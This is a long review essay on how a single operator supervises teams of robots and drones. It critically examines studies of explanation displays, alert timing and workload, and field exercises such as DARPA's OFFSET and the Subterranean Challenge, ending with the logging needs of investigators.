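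Another online study varied the content of the justifications during a treasure hunt guided by a fleet of drones. Some justifications were based on the outcome, such as a better expected return from the new route, and others on the surroundings, such as a scan that had made treasure less likely in one area. Both kinds could cover the next few steps or the whole task. Justifications based on outcomes led to the most compliance, the fastest decisions and the best scores, but those based on the surroundings got better ratings for trustworthiness, intelligence and ease of interpretation.

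Compliance was associated with good scores in this game, so reasons about outcomes may have worked best only because they made people comply. Luebbers and Hayes acknowledge that this link won't hold everywhere. They recommend reasons about outcomes where the robots are likely to be competent, and reasons about the surroundings where they aren't. *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024) describes the aim as nudging people to accept guidance with little effort when the robot is confident and to think harder when it is not.

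But someone has to know which case applies. A drone that is highly confident despite a faulty sensor would give the persuasive kind of reason for a bad route. In the vehicle-selection experiment described earlier, people also rejected fewer bad recommendations when the adviser was "highly confident". The augmented-reality studies differ from a supervisor's job in another way. They tested guidance that tells a person where to go, with reasons for that advice, whereas a supervisor wants to know where the drones are going.

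### Who speaks for the robots

An operator can also ask for the reason in words, using a conversational assistant such as MIRIAM, which works with underwater vehicles. Hastie and colleagues cite a study which found that adding MIRIAM to a graphical display can improve situation awareness. MIRIAM gives alerts, reports mission progress on request and explains a vehicle's behaviour by stating its current goal, as in the earlier example of the spiralling vehicle.

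Contact with underwater vehicles is intermittent, so more than one explanation may fit what the operator has seen. An assistant could give only explanations that are certain, or it could list all the possible ones. Hastie and colleagues think the choice depends on the domain and on how much safety is at stake. Giving only certain explanations may leave the operator with no answer during a long gap in contact. Listing all the possibilities gives the operator more to read, but it shows that the explanation is uncertain.

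The ORCA project put a "mediator robot" between the operator and a team of remote robots. The mediator was a Furhat, a talking robot head that can move its neck and change its facial expression. Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus used it to deal with a simulated emergency on an oil rig. They had three minutes to locate the problem, resolve it and assess the damage. A researcher helped run the dialogue behind the scenes.

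Each person did this twice, once with high control, where they chose which robot to send and where, and once with low control, where they approved a robot the mediator proposed. Trust did not differ significantly between the two arrangements overall, but the order affected answers to one question. People who started with low control expected the mediator to make errors 10% of the time (the median answer), compared with 20% for those who started with high control. Hastie and colleagues suggest that the first group learned from the mediator what a successful response looked like.

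The difference wouldn't be a safe basis for a design rule even if that explanation is right, because the trust questionnaire had 14 items.

If the researchers tested each item separately and the items were independent, the chance of at least one significant result by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Items about trust overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The study also had no version without the talking head, so it can't show whether a face helps. It measured trust but not understanding, and participants didn't have to judge whether a proposal was good. In the low-control version, the mediator reported that a robot called Husky 1 was available and asked whether to send it, but the study didn't test whether participants could tell when another robot would have been better.

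Language models could make such assistants more fluent, but the evidence from the language-model systems described earlier is mainly about command entry. In Tuzov and colleagues' tests, the system once wrongly reported that every robot had arrived, and greater fluency would probably make such a report more convincing. To test understanding, researchers could give operators a mix of true and false reports, then ask where each robot is, what it will do next and why.

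### Robots that announce their plans aloud

Robots can also explain their plans aloud to people nearby. In *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams*, Singh, Baranwal and colleagues (2020) had three talking, human-shaped Pepper robots pass objects around a table marked with nine squares. No robot could reach every square, so they had to cooperate. Before they moved, one robot announced which robot would move each object and where.

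The researchers wanted the announcements to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Their method combined up to four consecutive moves into one announcement if the moves involved the same robot or object. They compared it with announcing every move separately and with announcing random stretches of one to four moves. They used the same seven-move plan each time.

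Twenty-five people watched a video of each version and ranked the three. After the first video, they also wrote down the plan from memory.

| What the robots announced | People tested on recall | Average recall (0 to 1) | Average rank (1 = liked best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves grouped by robot or object | 8 | 0.61 | 2.08 |
| One move at a time | 9 | 0.58 | 2.40 |
| Random stretches of the plan | 8 | 0.29 | 1.52 |

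People liked the random version best, and the difference in liking was statistically significant. They also remembered it worst, but the difference in recall was not significant (p = 0.21), which is unsurprising with eight or nine people per version. Recall was almost the same for grouped and single moves, so the study provides little support for the grouping rule. Two participants said the robots seemed to interact properly only in the random version and to follow a script in the others.

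The announcements stated a team intention, since they covered what several robots were about to do. The recall test covered only what happened. For example, when a robot moved a yellow duck from square 4 to square 5 so that a red glass could pass through, a participant could get full marks without knowing the reason for the move.

### How much detail to give

After the design exercise with students, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested their revised drone interface on 78 crowd workers and seven people with drone experience. Each crowd worker watched one of five recorded missions, each about 90 seconds long, and the experienced group watched all five. The recording froze after a drone had explained its behaviour, and participants described what was happening, which tested their awareness of what the drones were doing and why.

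In two of the recordings, one drone found a person and another reported mist that wasn't there. One recording showed only a short label beside each drone, giving the event and the drone's response. The other added boxes with more detail and frames from the video. Among the crowd workers, 64% understood both events and both responses with the short labels, compared with 48% with the detailed boxes. With 78 people spread over five recordings, this difference could easily be due to chance. The short labels didn't make the job feel easier, as the median workload score was 86 with them and 84.5 with the detailed boxes.

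With the detailed boxes, 87% of people were aware of the false mist report, but only 25% noticed that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking a person, who might have been a casualty. The paper doesn't explain how this 25% fits with the 48% who supposedly understood both responses. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to explanations of actions that could jeopardise the mission, which seems sensible however these figures are reconciled.

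The crowd workers also checked less thoroughly when they had more detail to check. More than 80% looked at the video, or said they wanted to, when only one drone reported an event, but only about 20% looked at both videos when two drones did.

The paper also concludes that explanations made automation bias worse, but every recording included an explanation, so the experiment can't show what people would have believed without one. When a single drone mistook an object for a person, crowd workers answered 23% of questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% when a single drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed there was a person. The mistaken drone's video was hard to make out, and ten of the 15 complaints about recognising objects were about that recording.

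### Putting numbers on understanding and workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, offer a way to calculate how much a simplified picture leaves out. Let *X* be the full details, *Y* the quantity that the person needs to know and *Z* the simplified picture. The information-bottleneck method chooses the *Z* that maximises

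I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z).

The first term is the number of bits the picture keeps about what matters. The second, called complexity, is the number of bits it keeps about the details. A larger β gives a coarser picture. In their experiments, the researchers replaced the first term with distortion, the average squared error of the best guess someone could make about *Y* from the picture.

Suppose a map has eight zones that are equally likely to matter, and a robot's penalties for crossing them are 1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9 and 9.

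| How the map is coloured | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One colour everywhere | 0 | 12.5 |
| Two colours, for cheap and expensive zones | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two colours, each covering costs 1, 2, 8 and 9 | 1 | 12.5 |
| One colour for each cost | 2 | 0 |
| One colour for each zone | 3 | 0 |

The cheap-and-expensive map removes nearly all the error with a single bit. The map below it is just as complex but gives the operator no information about cost. Giving each zone its own colour adds a third bit that doesn't help. A detailed explanation can therefore add complexity with little benefit because its details are about the wrong thing, as they were in the false mist report.

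In two online experiments, people saw heat maps of what a simulated agent valued, with up to eight coloured regions. They ranked features by value and then chose the best path through a grid. The researchers analysed data from 45 people in each experiment. In the first, the heat map covered the grid, and distortion was strongly linked to poorer rankings (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for two sets of values) and poorer paths (−0.68 and −0.63). In the second, the values belonged to colours and the heat map was separate from the grid, so people had to apply information from one picture to another, as an operator does when the reason for a route appears in a side panel. The link with rankings was weaker (−0.47 and −0.40), and the link with paths was not significant.

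Complexity predicted workload less well. The four correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.53, and only one was significant by itself, though the relationship was significant when Sanneman and colleagues pooled the data within each experiment. So the method is better at identifying which simplifications will mislead people than at predicting their workload.

These experiments tested reasons, meaning what an agent values, but none involved a robot team with a plan to explain. A designer would also have to choose *Y*, and averaging the error can hide a rare danger. If an operator worries most about one zone where a robot could fall down a shaft, the calculation has to give that zone more weight than the others.

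### When to interrupt

The simplest interruption is a warning that something has gone wrong. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) asked 22 novices, mostly students, to keep simulated robots on their planned paths. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off course. Unless the participant redirected it within six seconds, it either stopped or returned to its path on its own. Each person did four sessions of two and a half minutes, with three or six robots and with or without warnings in a list beside the map. The analysis left out one person who preferred to watch and never intervened.

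Warnings helped people detect trouble. With six robots, the median number of stops fell from two without warnings to zero with them. Warnings also led people to react sooner to a drifting robot, by about two seconds with six robots and about one second with three.

The warnings also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that, with warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One described going from warning to warning and losing sight of the other robots. Bahodi and colleagues worry that this reduces situation awareness, though they didn't measure it directly. Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map, which might reduce the problem.

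The warnings identified the robot but did not show what it would do next. About 81% of participants said they tried to redirect robots by hand instead of waiting for them to recover. One participant wanted the display to show how likely a robot was to recover on its own. People's own predictions were unreliable. They rated the robots as more capable when there were six, but the total number of errors was the same, so each robot went wrong less often.

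Operators can also miss a warning when they aren't looking at the display. Nakano and Goodrich, in *Graphical Narrative Interfaces*, give the example of a rover whose camera fails and recovers while its operator is busy elsewhere. By the time the operator looks back, the screen may seem normal. They propose a running summary that compares the mission with its plan and connects events by time and cause. It could show what the rover expected, what it did instead, and why. Their prototype generated such summaries quickly, but its speed doesn't show whether operators would understand the mission better.

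### A robot that learns when to ask for help

A fixed rule for alerts can interrupt an operator for no good reason. A robot that has stopped for 12 seconds may be about to free itself, or it may be stuck where the operator can't help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to take both possibilities into account.

The researchers trained the software by reinforcement learning on records of 134 simulated exploration runs, with extra examples modelled on the 27 people from the earlier study of operator expertise. The software uses the robot's recent speed, the area it has explored and a map of its immediate surroundings to estimate the value of asking for help and of carrying on. During training, it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

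Ordinary progress earned 1 point at each step. A request that led to an intervention and then to new ground earned 6 to 11 points. If no help came, the request lost a point when the robot then made progress by itself and earned one when it stayed stuck. This scoring could reward unnecessary requests, because a robot might have covered the new ground without help. The researchers therefore replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

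Twenty people, mainly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules and one with alerts from the learned policy. The fixed rules triggered an alert if the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Participants placed waypoints to guide the robot when they thought it needed help. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly.

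| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy led to more exploration and lower workload than either alternative. These are the most convincing results, because each person tried all three conditions with a real robot and a competing task. The share of useful alerts is less reliable, because a policy that sends fewer alerts leaves more time for each one to count as useful. An alert counted as useful if the person intervened and the robot then covered new ground before the next alert or the end of the session.

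Participants hardly noticed the improvement in the alerts. They rated the two kinds almost equally useful, at 5.21 and 5.29, and trust did not differ significantly between conditions. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the alerts based on fixed rules felt trustworthy because they responded to things people could see, such as a stopped robot. Learned alerts may arrive before a problem is visible.

A robot's request for help would be a good time to explain why it is asking, but the experiment tested the timing of requests, not whether people understood the reasons for them. The software's two predictions could partly explain a request, for example that the robot probably can't get out alone and that a waypoint would probably help. They would not show the operator what was blocking the robot. With several robots, the operator would also need to know which request to answer first, and the researchers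 leave that case to future work.

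## Field exercises with one operator and many robots

In November 2021, at a mock town on the US Army's Fort Campbell base, one person in a virtual-reality headset sent out dozens of small drones and ground robots while dealing with high winds, flat batteries and a failing radio network. Laboratory studies of displays rarely include such problems. The exercise was the last of six in OFFSET, a programme on urban robot swarms from DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) follows the two people who took turns as "swarm commander" for one of the teams, and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

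The robots inspected buildings for clues, then searched for a high-value target and tried to secure it. Printed tags represented clues, civilians, enemies and bombs. An enemy tag could use Bluetooth to put a nearby robot out of the mission until a medic revived it.

### What the commander chose and what the software chose

The commander chose a tactic and usually a place, such as "surveil this building". The commander could also choose individual vehicles or a group, or let a program called the dispatcher select nearby vehicles with the right equipment. Each vehicle then planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

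The team also wrote mission plans in advance. A plan consisted of tactics that began when the commander gave a signal or when earlier tactics finished.

Inside the headset, the commander saw a three-dimensional model of the town, which they could turn, shrink and enlarge like a sand table.

| Level | What the display showed |
|---|---|
| One vehicle | Type, equipment, battery, current tactic, planned route, and whether its position reports were up to date |
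| A tactic | Type, target, progress, and the vehicles assigned to it |
| The mission plan | A tree floating above the town, with the start signals at the top and each tactic below the ones it had to wait for |

When the commander pointed at a tactic in the tree, its vehicles and area lit up on the map. The commander could also see from the tree when a tactic hadn't started because another was unfinished. The paper describes no display explaining why the dispatcher had picked a particular drone, but the selection rule was so simple that the commander could often work this out from the drones' equipment and positions.

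The commander can't rely on the dispatcher to choose vehicles when its rule leaves out something the commander cares about. The team mixed simulated vehicles with real ones, and the dispatcher treated them alike. In one shift, a colleague told the commander to launch only simulated drones, because a real one taking off by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander had to select the drones by hand. The icons marked which vehicles were simulated, but the commander also had to know that the dispatcher didn't use this information.

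Routes could be puzzling even though the display showed them. One commander said that placing a waypoint took "some superficial understanding" of the route planner. The planner might discard points that were too close together, stick to the roads, or send a robot all the way around the site. A commander would need to know how the planner usually behaved to tell whether such a detour meant something was wrong.

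### What overloaded the commanders

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. They counted 60 or more on a scale from 0 to 100 as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached that level (3.1%, though the paper reports 3.2%), which amounts to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours.

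The estimates varied widely between shifts. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range.

| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload | Commander's own workload rating (1 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% | 22 |
| 13 November | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% | 35 |
| 16 November (visitors' day) | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% | 44 |
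| 17 November, 12:00 | Changing mix during network failures | 6.1% | 33 |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% | 38 |

The number of robots explains little of the overload. The largest share of overload came in an hour with only 26 vehicles, all simulated, after the team had moved into a hotel conference room because of rain. Sensor estimates of average workload were higher for that hour than for any other shift, but the commander's own ratings were the lowest. Either the commander didn't notice the strain, or the algorithm was measuring something other than workload.

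The 3.2% figure is rough for other reasons too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers set visual workload to a constant taken from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Much of the workload of commanding 100 robots is probably visual, and a constant can't rise when there is more to look at. Stress seems to have pushed the estimates of physical workload too high, an error in the other direction. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values in the normal range.

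Designers can learn more from what the commanders were doing when they became overloaded. Choosing vehicles by hand was a common trigger, and one commander described being "stuck in the mud" whenever automatic assignment was unreliable. Other triggers were clearing jams of drones above the launch area and talking to colleagues outside the headset. Network trouble caused the longest stretch of overload, which lasted four and a quarter minutes. In another network failure, which the commander later described as "flying blind", the commander kept giving orders while the positions on the display lagged by half a minute or more.

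The highest single estimate, 70.2, came seven minutes into the visitors' day shift. Drones were flying back to the launch area, and the commander was trying to find out whether they had finished their work or been neutralised by an enemy tag. Drones also returned when their batteries ran low. These flights look the same on a map, but a drone that has finished its work needs a new task, a neutralised drone needs the medic, and a drone low on power needs a battery. The display marked neutralised vehicles and showed each vehicle's battery level, so the commander could check these facts one vehicle at a time. A count of returning drones by reason might have saved much of that effort, though nobody tested one.

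In the last shift, two commanders divided their team's part of the town between them, and neither could see the other's orders until the software had issued them. One found this arrangement easier, but the other found it harder, partly because it took effort to tell whether something near the boundary was "due to my actions" or the other commander's. The display could show a robot's tactic there without showing who had ordered it.

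### Developers as commanders

An experimenter asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes, and both commanders answered questions in a debriefing after the exercise. None of these measures tests comprehension. Without interrupting any more often, the experimenter could have added one question to each round, such as why a certain drone was returning or what a certain group would do next, and checked the answers against the logs.

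Both commanders knew the system unusually well. They had helped to build it since 2017, used the interface for several hours a week, and repaired it during missions. On 17 November, the display failed to show a tactic that the commander had just issued, and the commander fixed the fault. Later in the same shift, the commander changed a communication port to restore the vehicles' position reports. A fire officer with the same headset would not have been able to make these repairs. The exercise shows that people who helped to build the software can run a large swarm with it, but it isn't evidence that an outsider would understand the system's choices.

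The "single human" sent all the commands but had help. A colleague often decided which tactics to issue, and others changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the dispatcher's computer. On visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total passed 100 only after the team added simulated ones.

### CoSTAR's Copilot in the Subterranean Challenge

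DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which held its final in September 2021, also allowed one supervisor per team. The robots had an hour to search unknown tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks. Teams used far fewer robots than in OFFSET but often lost contact with them. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes how team CoSTAR's base station collected data and assigned tasks while it had a link to the robots. Without a link, the robots acted entirely on their own.

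*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface that CoSTAR's supervisor used. Its assistant, Copilot, mostly scheduled the tasks needed to launch the robots, including the supervisor's own. Preparing four robots involved about 60 tasks, each with a duration, a time window and a list of tasks that had to come first. Copilot recalculated the schedule about every 1.5 seconds. It carried out some tasks itself, retried those that failed and asked the supervisor to confirm others, such as sending a robot into the cave.

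An earlier version of the interface listed the next four tasks for the whole team, which worked badly once there were several robots. The new version put each robot's tasks beside its health readings, with a map of all the robots to the right. The designers borrowed from strategy games, in which players keep switching between one unit and the whole battle. If a robot fell over, its status flashed red, and the supervisor could go to it with one click.

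Kaufmann and colleagues measured how quickly the robots entered the course. In the first preliminary run of the final event, six robots went in within five and a half minutes. At an earlier event in 2020, without Copilot and with an older interface, the robots had averaged more than five and a half minutes each. Between the two events, the team had also gained a year and a half of practice and changed other parts of its system, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from Copilot.

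They also recorded which programs the supervisor used. At the earlier event, the supervisor had spent more than half the time in RViz, a standard viewer for robot data. The new interface almost removed the need for RViz, except in the final run, when the supervisor went back to it to look at cost maps, which show how risky a robot rates the ground around it. This supervisor knew where to find the maps, but the new interface left them out, even though they are often the reason a robot stops or takes a detour.

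The researchers tracked the mouse cursor to estimate what the supervisor was looking at, since the cursor tends to stay fairly close to a person's gaze. They treated it as inactive if it hadn't moved for ten seconds, so someone who stopped to read a long explanation could drop out of the data. Cursor positions can indicate which parts of the screen people use, but they don't measure what people learn there. The paper also reports that the layout helped the operator trust the system, but this was an observation during development, and the researchers left a structured assessment of workload to future work.

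### An auction with the bids on display

A team from CSIRO (Australia's national science agency), Georgia Tech and the company Emesent came second in the same final. Chen, O'Brien and colleagues describe how the team's ground robots divided the work by auction in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*. Each robot bid on open tasks according to their reward, the effort involved and its past failures. All robots in contact applied the same rules to the same bids, so they agreed on who had won. The operator could raise or lower the priority of a task or a whole region, and any bid at a higher priority beat every bid at a lower one.

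The map showed tasks as pins, green if a robot was working on them and red if they were unassigned. Blue lines joined each robot to its tasks in the order it planned to do them. Clicking a pin showed the assigned robot, its bid and the task's priority.

This is closer to a reason for a robot's choice than anything in the description of the OFFSET display. If a robot passes a nearby task to reach a distant one, the operator can check whether the distant task has a higher priority. But the winning bid explains little unless the operator can also see the losing bids. In the corridor example, the operator couldn't tell from R1's bid for T2 alone that R2 was the wrong robot to send there.

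Chen and colleagues propose an optional overlay that would show whether a robot chose or passed over a task because of a conflict with another robot, a priority region or a direct order. The operator would then no longer have to "speculate why selections were made during the run". This is good evidence that the operator had to speculate even with the bids on the screen.

Sometimes robots picked tasks that the operator hadn't intended because the operator had mistakenly set a priority region that didn't quite cover the area they had in mind. The overlay could help by showing that a task was just outside the region. Without it, an operator might blame the auction and start driving the robot by hand.

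The team measured how much of the final run each robot spent under three kinds of control.

| Robot | Default tasks, no intervention | Tasks the operator had assigned or prioritised | Direct commands or remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 66% | 4% | 30% |
| Bear (tracked) | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| Bluey (legged) | 14% | 73% | 13% |
| Bingo (legged) | 11% | 73% | 17% |

These results show who was steering, which doesn't establish the paper's claim that the interface gave the operator a clear overview. Bear was under direct command for most of the run because the operator used it to try to restore contact with both legged robots. An operator might also leave a robot alone either because they understood its plan or because they had no time to look at it.

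The evidence about understanding comes from one operator, who found the interface effective and liked seeing the tasks' locations and states on the map. The operator also used the spoken warnings in an unplanned way, to tell when a robot was back in contact, because its undelivered warnings played in a burst as soon as it reconnected. Chen and colleagues recommend a dedicated sound for losing and regaining contact.

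If two groups of robots lost contact with each other, both might assign the same task until they reconnected. A table beside the map showed the time since each robot's last message, so the operator could judge which blue lines might be out of date.

Second place in a demanding competition is an achievement, but it depended on the robots, sensors and radios as well as the interface. The laboratory studies of displays compared interfaces under the same conditions, but neither team did this.

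### Single-operator trials in 2026

Armed forces and manufacturers now want one operator to control groups of different vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports a 19 November announcement about the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme. The programme began in January 2026 with a competition for companies to demonstrate software that coordinates different types of unmanned vehicles. The evaluation was meant to find technology that would let operators "task, manage and understand" these systems.

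Understanding was therefore a stated aim. The wording doesn't make clear whether the software tells operators why it chose a certain vehicle, or how the evaluators judged whether anyone understood it. An official on the programme also said that the work would reduce operators' workload. That is separate from understanding, because operators also have less to do if they stop asking why the software chose a vehicle.

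The evaluation favoured software that works with any make of vehicle. Such software lets the operator order a search without learning the details of every drone. But those details may still explain why a particular drone was given a task, for example because it has a better camera or because another drone has a shorter range. A version of this problem arose in OFFSET when the dispatcher treated real and simulated drones alike.

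Companies are testing similar systems. Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that Aeronautics, an Israeli drone maker, says it has demonstrated one person controlling several aircraft. These announcements don't show how much the operators understood, because one person could control several aircraft with anything from a bare map to a full account of the software's reasons.

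### Explanations during a mission and records for investigators

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of ethical questions about drone swarms in disasters, distinguishes what the operator needs during a mission from what an investigator needs later. The operator needs a short reason at the right moment, for example that the swarm has prioritized a spot because of an 85% thermal match and unusual movement. When a mission goes wrong, an investigator will want to know why the robots acted as they did and whether the operator should have stopped them. That requires a tamper-proof record with enough detail to reconstruct the swarm's decisions, including which data and software version it used.

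A complete log is far too long to read during a rescue, and a short reason leaves out most of what an investigator would want to check, so neither can replace the other. An explanation written afterwards may also rely on facts that never reached the operator's screen, so it could describe correctly what the robots did and still be unfair to the operator.

Longo warns that a log may show that an operator approved the category a drone assigned to a casualty, but not how uncertain the category was or what the operator could have known. The operator then takes the blame for a failure that began with the sensors or the design. Longo recommends recording the reasons available at the time. He bases this argument on a literature review, not on tests of logging systems, but gaps in OFFSET's logs show why it matters.

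In the shift with two commanders, the log of tactics didn't record which commander had issued each one. It also omitted the tactics from the mission plan, so Adams and colleagues had to use video and an experimenter's notes to work out when the commander had launched the plan. Someone investigating a collision near the boundary might have been unable to tell from the log whose order had sent the drone there.

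A more serious case happened on 17 November, when the commander launched the mission plan at 13:31 in strong wind and one type of drone began to fall from the sky almost immediately. The display wasn't receiving the vehicles' reports, so the log wrongly shows that nothing took off until 13:36. Colleagues had been asking for the drones to be recalled, but the commander couldn't give the order until the reports came back, and began doing so at 13:37. From the launch and recall times alone, an investigator might conclude that the commander had hesitated for six minutes. To establish what happened, the investigator would need a record of what was on the commander's display and which commands were working, as well as what the drones did.
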